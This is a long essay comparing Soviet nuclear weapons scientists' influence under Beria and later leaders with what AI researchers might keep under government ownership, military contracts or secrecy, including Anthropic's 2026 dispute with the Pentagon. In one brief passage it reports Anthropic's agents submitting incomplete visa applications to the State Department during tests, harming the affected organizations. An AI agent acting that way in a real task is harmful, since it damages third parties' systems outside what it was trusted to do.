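# What Soviet weapons scientists' experience implies for AI researchers' leverage under state control

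## The Soviet weapons scientists and the question their record raises for AI

The Soviet Union started a small research project on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, and kept designing nuclear weapons until the state dissolved in December 1991. The physicists who did this work had only one possible employer, the government, which owned their laboratories, kept their work secret and decided where they could live and travel. Most of them believed in the project, at least at first. Some later tried to change government policy on testing bombs, building missile defences and using the weapons.

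The Soviet scientists' record bears on which kinds of influence AI researchers would keep if their work moved from company control to state control. Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and researchers at those companies can argue with their managers, leave for a competitor or talk to the press. A government might take charge of that work by acquiring the laboratories, directing them through contracts, or making the research secret. "State control" here means any such arrangement in which a government, rather than a company, decides what AI researchers build or who may use it.

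### Leverage, voice and exit

Two of the terms needed here come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person could credibly leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and then nobody is left to complain. Loyalty, his third term, delays exit and so gives voice more time to work.

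Adapted to scientists in a weapons programme, voice means trying to change a decision by speaking, privately or publicly, while remaining in the system. Exit means refusing a task, leaving the programme or leaving the country, so a physicist who turns down bomb work but keeps his university post has exited. Leverage is researchers' ability to change what the state decides about their work, and both voice and exit are meant to produce it. A researcher has gained no leverage if a minister reads their memo, thanks them and carries on as planned.

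A scientist can have a good deal of leverage over one decision and none over another, and the Soviet record makes little sense unless three kinds of influence stay separate:

- influence over how the work is done (which design to pursue, whom to hire, which deadlines are realistic);
- influence over whether the state builds or tests a weapon at all;
- influence over whether the state uses it.

A letter of December 1952 is an example of influence over how the work is done. That June, the philosopher Alexander Maximov had attacked Einstein's physics in the navy's newspaper as ideologically hostile. A similar campaign had already wrecked Soviet genetics. Eleven physicists wrote to Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief who ran the atomic project, that relativity and quantum theory were the theoretical basis of atomic technology. No purge of physics followed, and the online history *«The Installation»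 and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* credits the letter. It probably helped, but Stalin's death less than three months later may also be part of the reason.

The scientists' advice counted for less on whether to build a weapon, even when they were in favor. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives an example in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists met at the weapons laboratory, concluded that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, and recommended going ahead. Beria did nothing with the recommendation. He had a decent reason to wait, since he was preoccupied with the first fission test and a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. But he acted only after President Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, news that ran in the *New York Times* at the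 start of February 1950. Beria then immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of the month.

The early record on the use of these weapons consists mostly of private dismay. After the hydrogen bomb test of 1955, the project's scientific director told a friend that no one must ever be allowed to use such a weapon, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book. The chemist Istvan Hargittai, who has written widely on Soviet scientists, says that during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the physicist Yakov Zeldovich heard talk of dropping a nuclear bomb on Israel. Zeldovich left a suicide note with someone he trusted and resolved to kill himself if it happened. Hargittai gives no source, so the story deserves some caution. If it is true, one of the country's most decorated weapons designers could think of no better way to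 object.

### The programme under Beria

Stalin ordered a research project on uranium in September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, and it stayed small for three years. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in May 1945 the project's leaders were still asking for only 400 more people for the main laboratory, including support staff.

Hiroshima led Stalin to expand the Soviet atomic project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the small group that governed the country in wartime. It placed all atomic work under a Special Committee chaired by Beria. Two of the Special Committee's nine members were scientists. Scientists held eight of the eleven seats on the Technical Council below it, but the council's task was the preliminary examination of scientific and technical questions. The Special Committee supervised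 everything from uranium mines to the bomb itself, and had to go to Stalin when it needed a government decision. Scientists were therefore well represented where the state worked out how to do the job, but few took part in deciding what the job was.

The same edict barred all outside organizations and individuals from demanding information about the work without special permission. A physicist who lost an argument inside the project would have had trouble finding an ally elsewhere in the government, because hardly anyone there was allowed to know what the argument was about.

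Within those limits, the scientists did shape the work. Chernyshev (2025), in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*, writes that the scientists themselves set the programmes, plans and deadlines. He works at the weapons centre in Sarov and his tone is celebratory, but the facts support him at least on deadlines. The original plan called for a first test in 1947. Stalin met the committee and the leading scientists in the Kremlin that January and heard a status report. The test slipped by two years, and nobody was harshly punished for the delay.

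By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the programme in one way or another, according to official figures that Holloway cites, most of them in mining and construction. Three tests mark its progress:

- On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a fission device, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Under pressure to be quick, the designers had copied an American plutonium bomb from material that spies supplied.
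- On 12 August 1953 it tested its first thermonuclear device, which also draws energy from fusing light nuclei. The yield was about 400 kilotons.
- On 22 November 1955 it tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb with a yield of 1.6 megatons. The 1953 design had limited room to grow, and the two-stage principle removed that limit.

### The scientists and the leaders

Several physicists recur throughout this history. Igor Kurchatov (1903–1960) was scientific director of the whole project, from uranium enrichment to the reactors, and dealt with Beria directly. Yulii Khariton (1904–1996) was chief designer at the weapons laboratory from its founding in 1946 and remained its scientific head until 1992. Yakov Zeldovich (1914–1987) worked with Khariton on the theory of chain reactions before the war and later led one of the two theoretical groups competing to design a hydrogen bomb. Pyotr Kapitsa (1894–1984),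 who had spent about twelve years in Cambridge, sat with Kurchatov on the Special Committee, complained to Stalin about Beria, and was out of the project by mid-1946.

Andrei Sakharov (1921–1989) devised the layered design tested in 1953. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he also made the key contribution to the bomb of 1955. He later appealed to Soviet leaders to limit testing, and from 1968 he criticized the state in public.

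These men and their colleagues served under several leaders, and the same request could get a very different response a few years later.

| Leader | In power | Events for the weapons scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Stalin | late 1920s to March 1953 | Crash programme from 1945; first atomic test |
| Collective leadership, with Georgy Malenkov as premier | March to September 1953 | Beria's arrest in June; first thermonuclear test |
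| Nikita Khrushchev | September 1953 to October 1964 | Two-stage hydrogen bomb; test-ban treaty of 1963 |
| Leonid Brezhnev | October 1964 to November 1982 | Sakharov's removal from secret work (1968) and exile to the city of Gorky (1980) |
| Yuri Andropov | November 1982 to February 1984 | Sakharov still in exile |
| Konstantin Chernenko | February 1984 to March 1985 | Sakharov still in exile |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | March 1985 to December 1991 | Sakharov's release (1986) |

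Khrushchev became First Secretary of the Communist Party in September 1953 but shared power with Malenkov for some time, so the transition was more gradual than the table shows.

### Life in the closed city

The weapons laboratory, officially Design Bureau No. 11, occupied the town of Sarov, the site of a former monastery about 400 kilometres from Moscow. The government removed the town from maps and gave it a series of cover names, the best known being Arzamas-16. Sakharov and his colleagues called it "the Installation".

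By 1948 the authorities controlled all of the town's contact with the outside world, as the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) describes. Barbed wire and guards surrounded the town, and nobody came or went without permission. Because the security services distrusted typists, scientists wrote their reports by hand, with code words for anything sensitive ("zero points" stood for neutrons). Khariton and a few others had bodyguards round the clock. Informers were widespread. When Sakharov visited in 1949, Zeldovich advised him to know as little as possible about anything that did not concern him.

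That advice describes compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. In the Soviet programme, Kurchatov saw the intelligence from Britain and America, and Khariton saw part of it, but most of their physicists did not know it existed. Some assumed that another Soviet team was working on the same problem, and others thought that Kurchatov had marvellous intuition. People in that position can judge whether a calculation is right, but they are badly placed to judge whether the programme as a whole is wise, or to contradict an official who claims to know more.

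The scientists' material conditions were excellent. Sakharov received an enormous salary by Soviet standards and half of a comfortable cottage, while people in the surrounding villages lived in extreme poverty. Prisoners had built the roads, the test areas and the housing, and every morning between 1950 and 1953 Sakharov saw columns of them pass his curtained windows, followed by guard dogs. Khariton had a private railway car, and Hargittai calls his forty-six years there a "golden cage".

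The weapons program confined its scientists, but it also protected them. Several leading weapons physicists, including Khariton and Zeldovich, were Jewish, and there was an antisemitic campaign in Stalin's last years. According to Holloway, Beria protected them because they were useful, and for as long as they were. When a party commission targeted Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the Installation who had openly defended genetics, Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed him. Beria asked whether it really did, Khariton said yes, and the matter ended there. Sakharov went further and suffered no consequences. In the autumn of 1948 he refused an invitation to join the Communist Party and told the security general who had made it that he condemned the mass arrests.

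Nobody could count on this protection. Each nuclear plant had an official known as "Beria's representative", who kept watch as a kind of deputy director. One secret policeman told Khariton at a banquet that he received a great many letters denouncing Khariton, but that there was no need to worry because he didn't believe any of them. The scientists also passed around a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, then turned it into a list of honours, so that those due for execution became Heroes of Socialist Labour. No one has found the list, and Holloway doubts that it existed. He takes the story as evidence of how the scientists understood their situation, which seems the right way to use it.

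### What the Soviet case can show

This case is useful because much of it stays constant. One profession worked for one employer, in the same closed towns, under every leader from Stalin to Gorbachev, and Khariton held a senior post at the same laboratory throughout. If scientists had more success with one leader than with another, state ownership cannot explain the difference, because the state owned everything under both.

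The comparison is hard to interpret, however, because Stalin died in March 1953 and the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed that August. Holloway warns that the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Khrushchev may have treated nuclear weapons differently because he was a different man from Stalin, or because the weapons had become much more destructive.

The first ten years also offer few cases of resistance to study. In the United States, the scientists on the government's General Advisory Committee opposed the hydrogen bomb before Truman approved it, partly on moral grounds. Holloway finds no similar opposition among Soviet scientists until the 1955 test. A few physicists declined to join, which they could do if they kept their reasons quiet. Those who took part mostly thought that their country, which had just lost some 27 million people, needed its own bomb to deter the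 Americans. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of how much leverage they had, since people who agree with a decision have no reason to test whether they could change it.

The case is extreme. Stalin's police could imprison or shoot a scientist, with no independent court or newspaper to object. Soviet physicists had also never worked for private companies, so their history shows how much influence they had under state control, but not directly how much scientists would lose if control passed from a company to the state. How far any of this applies to a democracy is debatable. But the influence scientists did have under such conditions is better evidence about state control in general than the influence they lacked, because terror could explain the lack.

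## Identifying the form of state control: ownership, military contracts or secrecy

For the Soviet weapons scientists, state ownership, military work and secrecy always went together. A government that wanted control of AI could impose them separately. It could nationalize a laboratory and still let the staff publish. It could pay a private laboratory to adapt its models for the armed forces. It could also classify research that it neither owned nor paid for.

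To see how much leverage researchers would lose under state ownership, military contracts or secrecy, it helps to ask who employs them, who decides how to use their work, who may know about it, and what happens to people who disobey. The answers below are for the United States.

| Change | Who employs the researcher | Who decides on use | Who may know | What disobedience costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
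| None (private, civilian work) | A company | The company, within the law | Whoever the company allows | Dismissal, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Government ownership | The state, or a contractor running the laboratory for it | Officials | Depends on the agency | Dismissal; prosecution for striking |
| Military contract | Still the company | The company and the military, by negotiation | Depends on the contract | For the company, lost business; for the researcher, dismissal |
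| Secrecy | Whoever did before | Whoever did before, with fewer people able to object | People with a clearance and a need to know | Loss of clearance and job, or prison |

State ownership makes the government the employer, though sometimes only indirectly. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos from 1943, while the government decided what they built and what became of it. Scientists who work for the state can still publish. NASA employs thousands of scientists and engineers and publishes much of their work. American public employees have some protection for their speech that private employees lack, because the First Amendment restricts governments but not companies. But the Supreme Court held in 2006 that it doesn't cover what public employees say as part of their official duties. Researchers who became federal employees would also lose the right to strike, because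 it is a crime for federal employees to do so. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking.

Under a military contract, researchers work for a company rather than the state. They can still resign and join a competitor, and their managers can still refuse terms they dislike. The government also hires some engineers directly, and those engineers give up the protection of a company. Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions* mentions Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to recruit software engineers for national security work.

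### Clearances, classification and compartmentalization

Classification is a legal rule that makes unauthorized disclosure of specified information punishable. Most American classification rests on an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009. An authorized official judges how much damage disclosure would do to national security and marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so if a company invents a training method with its own money, officials generally can't classify it just because it is important.

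Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It takes in all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Data on these subjects are secret from the moment they exist, even if nobody has marked them as secret, unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers therefore call them "born secret". The definition makes no exception for people outside the government. Someone who discloses Restricted Data in order to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years for someone who only had reason to believe that the disclosure would have that effect.

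In 1979 the government tried to enforce the "born secret" rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the explanation together from unclassified reading and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

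Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. If it passed one, a researcher at a private company who found a better way to train a model could be holding a state secret before telling anyone, even without changing employers or working under a military contract. This would be the quickest way for a government to stop researchers from speaking publicly, and it wouldn't require buying shares in their companies.

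A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. An employer or agency must sponsor the applicant, who lists foreign relatives, travel, debts and drug use, and investigators check the answers. Agencies normally grant clearances only to citizens, and many AI researchers are foreigners. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question an agency's refusal to grant one. An official who wants to remove a troublesome scientist may therefore find it easier to withdraw a clearance than to prove misconduct. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, though the Commission's final ruling relied on his character and associations.

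People with access to classified information sign a lifelong secrecy agreement, and many must submit their writing for review even after they leave the job. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government had not claimed that it contained secrets.

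American agencies compartmentalize secret work too, so even a Top Secret clearance doesn't give access to every Top Secret document. The most sensitive programmes have their own access lists, and their staff work in secure rooms where phones are forbidden. In an AI laboratory run this way, one team might test whether a model deceives its users while another adapts the same model for targeting, and the two teams couldn't discuss their work with each other. Cleared employees who object can still go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not to a journalist or a friend at another laboratory who might tell them whether their worry is reasonable.

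### Who wants nationalization, and who opposes it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the national security agencies to step in as AI became more powerful, and some form of government project to exist by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought no start-up could protect such a technology from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. He didn't insist on public ownership, and suggested the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin. Researchers at the site would probably still have a private employer, but they would work in secret and for military purposes. No such project is publicly known as of December 2026, though the dates he gave have not yet passed.

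Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that soft nationalization, in which the government increasingly directs laboratories that stay privately owned, was more likely than outright seizure. Seizing a company is expensive, legally doubtful and likely to drive away the people who make it valuable. Officials can already use contracts, security requirements, export rules and informal pressure, and can add to them one at a time. This argument has held up fairly well so far. Researchers could find this kind of control hard to recognize from inside, since their employer could lose control without any single day marking the change.

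*America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025 by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is the fullest plan for a government project. They concluded from interviews with security specialists and laboratory staff that existing data centres and laboratories were badly exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage. The project they proposed would need tight security from the start. They also worried about who would control the people in charge of it.

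Proposals for state control of AI companies multiplied in 2026, and most concern money as much as security. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the big AI companies, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and senior Trump officials held preliminary talks with companies about shares or profit-sharing. President Trump told *TIME* that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, which relays the interview, adds that OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 percent government stake. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

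In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and complains that the public cannot see what happens inside the laboratories. Nationalization would not necessarily change that. The Soviet public owned the nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, at least in theory, but the state kept it off maps.

Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for giving the government stakes in private firms after years of calling Democrats socialists. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, argues against such stakes in more depth. He says competing firms try many approaches and markets discover which ones work, but if the government co-owns the firms, officials end up choosing which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. He expects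 this to reduce innovation and freedom of speech, and would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation. His point about competition also applies to researchers, who can threaten to leave only while another employer is hiring.

Thierer uses "soft" nationalization for equity stakes and profit-sharing, and objects to them as much as to outright ownership. For researchers, though, these arrangements could be very different from outright ownership. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and, according to CoinGape, received no board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the Treasury a share of the profits but no formal say over what researchers build, although the company might defer more to the president if the government were a shareholder. Some proposals would instead give the government control without a large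 share of the profits. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes "golden shares", which would let a government veto company decisions that threaten public safety. One such share could transfer more control than Sanders's 50 percent, depending on who held the voting rights to that stock.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that AI was too unreliable to control weapons safely and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

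After months of negotiations, the Pentagon set a deadline in late February 2026 and made two threats. One was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders for national defence. The other was to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. The Pentagon did not carry out the first threat, so nobody knows whether a court would let the government use the law to make a company retrain a model or remove its restrictions, a much more unusual demand than requiring a factory to fill the army's steel orders first.

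It did carry out the second. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March. Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, with these results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the first statute. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process, according to a CNN report quoted by CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.
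- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one.

The majority on the Washington court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court reasoned that because Anthropic trains the model and builds restrictions into it, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would fail to do work the military considered authorized. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the court found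 it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the statute, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems more natural for a law about hidden dangers in equipment, since a company that announces what its product won't do is hardly sabotaging the customer. But the majority also has a point, because a general whose software stops in the middle of an operation faces much the same problem even if the supplier had warned him.

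On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they complained that Hegseth announced his decision before supplying reasons for it. They also thought developers would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

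For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work, but the rest of the government may still buy it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, found in September that the military was also deploying other frontier models tuned for its own use.

The affair shows that a private company can refuse the American military and survive, an option no Soviet design bureau had. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that it lost billions of dollars in business, but Anthropic kept its restrictions, won in one court and has since sold shares to the public. Leverage, as used here, requires the state to change its decision, and the Pentagon instead looked for other suppliers when Anthropic withheld its own product.

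OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it punished Anthropic for demanding. Perhaps it objected mainly to Anthropic's insistence on deciding for itself, or to being contradicted in public. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation fits the second explanation. OpenAI describes its role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", a position that is easier for a defence secretary to accept.

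Unlike Soviet physicists, who could not build their objections into a bomb, AI researchers can influence how their work is used by training a model to refuse certain tasks. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon may treat that training as a reason to exclude the supplier. The researchers also depended on their employer. Employees at several laboratories wrote open letters about military use, but Anthropic could refuse because its management chose to and it had the money for lawyers. In a nationalized laboratory, the government would be the management and would decide whether to refuse.

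### The Super Intelligence Force and the pressure for secrecy

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he has ordered agencies to call "super intelligence". The force is a committee chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the government's personnel office. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members.

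The White House has released few details of the Super Intelligence Force's powers. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* obtained the group's charter, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarizes their findings. The group has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists one of them as "model control and accountability". None of this puts a laboratory under government command. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat,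 has criticized the group for lacking a strategy backed by Congress.

Clayton talks as if he had more authority than the charter seems to give him. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, he said that officials had "immediately told" the company to help the affected organizations repair their systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that mandatory reporting was still only under consideration. This is a very mild form of soft nationalization, in which officials tell a company what to do and the company has good reasons to comply whether or not a law requires it.

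Secrecy could advance faster than ownership or military control, because the companies want some of it themselves. On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and on 9 October the FBI arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi citizen. Prosecutors say that meetings in the room often dealt with research, product plans and relations with the government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The engineer has been charged but not convicted, and prosecutors do not explain in the complaint what he meant to do with any recordings. OpenAI has found no sign that he improperly took model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

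The charge was illegal interception of conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. If the meetings had been classified, espionage laws with heavier penalties could have applied. The case is already being discussed in terms of national security. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of such technology "a serious threat to our national security", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI said that it protects its technology and people "as a matter of national importance", according to Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals.

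Locked rooms, smaller meetings and background checks would be justified if there were real spying, but they also reduce the number of colleagues who know enough to object to a decision. A company can compartmentalize its research without an order from the US government, and the habits would already be in place if an order came.

### What the US government controls in December 2026

The government controls its own purchases. It chooses which models the military uses, can exclude a supplier whose restrictions it dislikes, and can limit classified work to people with clearances. It also has some influence over what contractors tell Congress, which lets it restrict who learns about their work without classifying it. Defense Daily reports that Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks for information about their work, and to work with the White House on the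 response.

The federal government does not own the frontier laboratories or employ most of their researchers, and it has announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. It generally cannot classify what a company discovers with its own money. Federal testing of models before release is voluntary under an executive order of June 2026, as are the commitments that companies signed at the White House in September. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece calling for much stricter rules, points out that frontier AI is not licensed and that no legal authority exists to halt it before it becomes too dangerous. States can act on their own, as California's attorney general did in November by suing OpenAI over its testing practices.

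Companies also still decide when to train their models. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026) reports that he wanted more time for security and alignment work, moved the start from November to January, and might postpone it again. He also asked governments to set rules for the most capable systems. Kurchatov could tell Stalin that a bomb would be late, but he could not have announced that he was pausing the work for safety reasons.

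## Judging how far the state depends on its researchers

A government that takes over a laboratory still needs people to do the research. If few people can do it and new ones take years to train, officials have a reason to treat the existing staff well, and perhaps to listen to them. Soviet nuclear physicists were in that position in 1945 and for several years afterwards.

At the end of that year, Chernyshev writes, the country's main physics institutes employed just over 340 physicists, and only about 140 physicists were working on nuclear problems. Spies had already supplied much of what the physicists needed to know, but a government can make little use of secret documents it can't judge. In October 1941 Moscow obtained a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible, and for about a year nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the capital, and Beria suspected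 the agents of passing on disinformation. In late 1942 officials finally showed the report to Kurchatov. He replied that very good physicists had clearly written it, and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly.

The government soon began to make its physicists easier to replace. In December 1945 it ordered universities to train specialists in nuclear physics. Kurchatov, Kapitsa and their colleague Abram Alikhanov had suggested this themselves, because they needed help with an enormous job. By Chernyshev's figures, 760 specialists graduated for the atomic project in 1949 and 1,200 in 1950. According to The Independent's *Obituary* of Khariton, Beria also sent two leading mathematicians to the Installation before the first thermonuclear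 test, apparently to replace its leaders, Khariton and his deputy, if the test failed.

The Bolsheviks had done something similar before, on a larger scale. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov's *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* describes how scientists and engineers who weren't communists held senior government posts in the 1920s because the new regime had few experts of its own. Experts like these planned the country's electrification. In 1928 the authorities accused engineers in the mining town of Shakhty of an anti-Soviet conspiracy, and over the next few years younger specialists with a Soviet education took many of the senior posts. Most of the older experts still had work, but their expertise alone no longer got them into government.

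### The cancelled conference of 1949

The best-known story about the physicists' value to Stalin concerns a conference that never took place. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, won Stalin's backing, and the authorities told biologists to follow him. Physicists at Moscow University resented their rivals at the Academy of Sciences, who had more prestige and money. They now saw a chance to accuse them of "idealism", meaning support for theories that supposedly denied the independent existence of matter. Relativity and quantum mechanics were the obvious theories to attack.

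The minister of higher education and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, proposed a national conference of about 600 participants for 21 to 26 March 1949. An organizing committee held forty-one sessions to prepare for it, where speakers searched their colleagues' books for philosophical errors and for "cosmopolitanism", a charge that fell mostly on Jews. The committee's draft resolution condemned several eminent physicists by name, including Kapitsa and the theorist Lev Landau. The resolution would have done more to change who ran Soviet physics than to ban any theory. But the conference did not open on 21 March.

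In the usual account, Beria asked Kurchatov whether relativity and quantum mechanics were idealist, and Kurchatov answered that without them there would be no bomb. Beria took this to Stalin. The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of Holloway's book, says Stalin called off the conference and told Beria to "Leave them in peace". People who tell the story usually add that Stalin said they could always shoot the physicists later.

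The versions disagree on some basic points. In one, Beria himself proposes the purge and Kurchatov talks him out of it. In another, Kurchatov goes straight to Stalin and warns him that even a philosophical debate would wreck the production schedule. Nobody has found a document that supports any of them, and the surviving paperwork suggests a routine postponement. On 2 April the minister proposed 10 May as a new date, in a letter that Vavilov had not signed, though he had signed all the earlier proposals. The head of the party's propaganda department then advised a postponement because the preparations had been poor, and he named no new date. The Central Committee's Secretariat agreed on 9 April, apparently without much discussion. Vavilov seems to have been in the room on other business. There is no sign that Beria or Stalin took part, and Kurchatov, still five months from his first successful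 test, had less standing in March 1949 than the story implies. Vavilov may have outmanoeuvred the organizers.

Vizgin (1999) takes the opposite view in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, arguing that physicists used the bomb as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s and so saved their field from the fate of genetics. They certainly used it this way at least once, in a letter eleven of them sent to Beria in December 1952. Landau is supposed to have joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books gives more of the credit to the physicists, several of whom had great courage, and to the lack of an ambitious charlatan like Lysenko among them.

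Scholars who had nothing to do with weapons are a useful comparison, because some of them also protected themselves or their fields. In 1950 Stalin dropped a fashionable anti-Western theory of language and restored conventional linguistics, although the bomb project did not need linguists. *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* (2020) describes scholars who defended scientific standards under rigid party supervision. According to *Why Was Lina Shtern Not Executed?*, the physiologist escaped a likely death sentence because she understood how much foreign affairs mattered to Soviet science policy. Even Lysenko received harsh criticism inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years, as Pollock (2017) discusses in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*.

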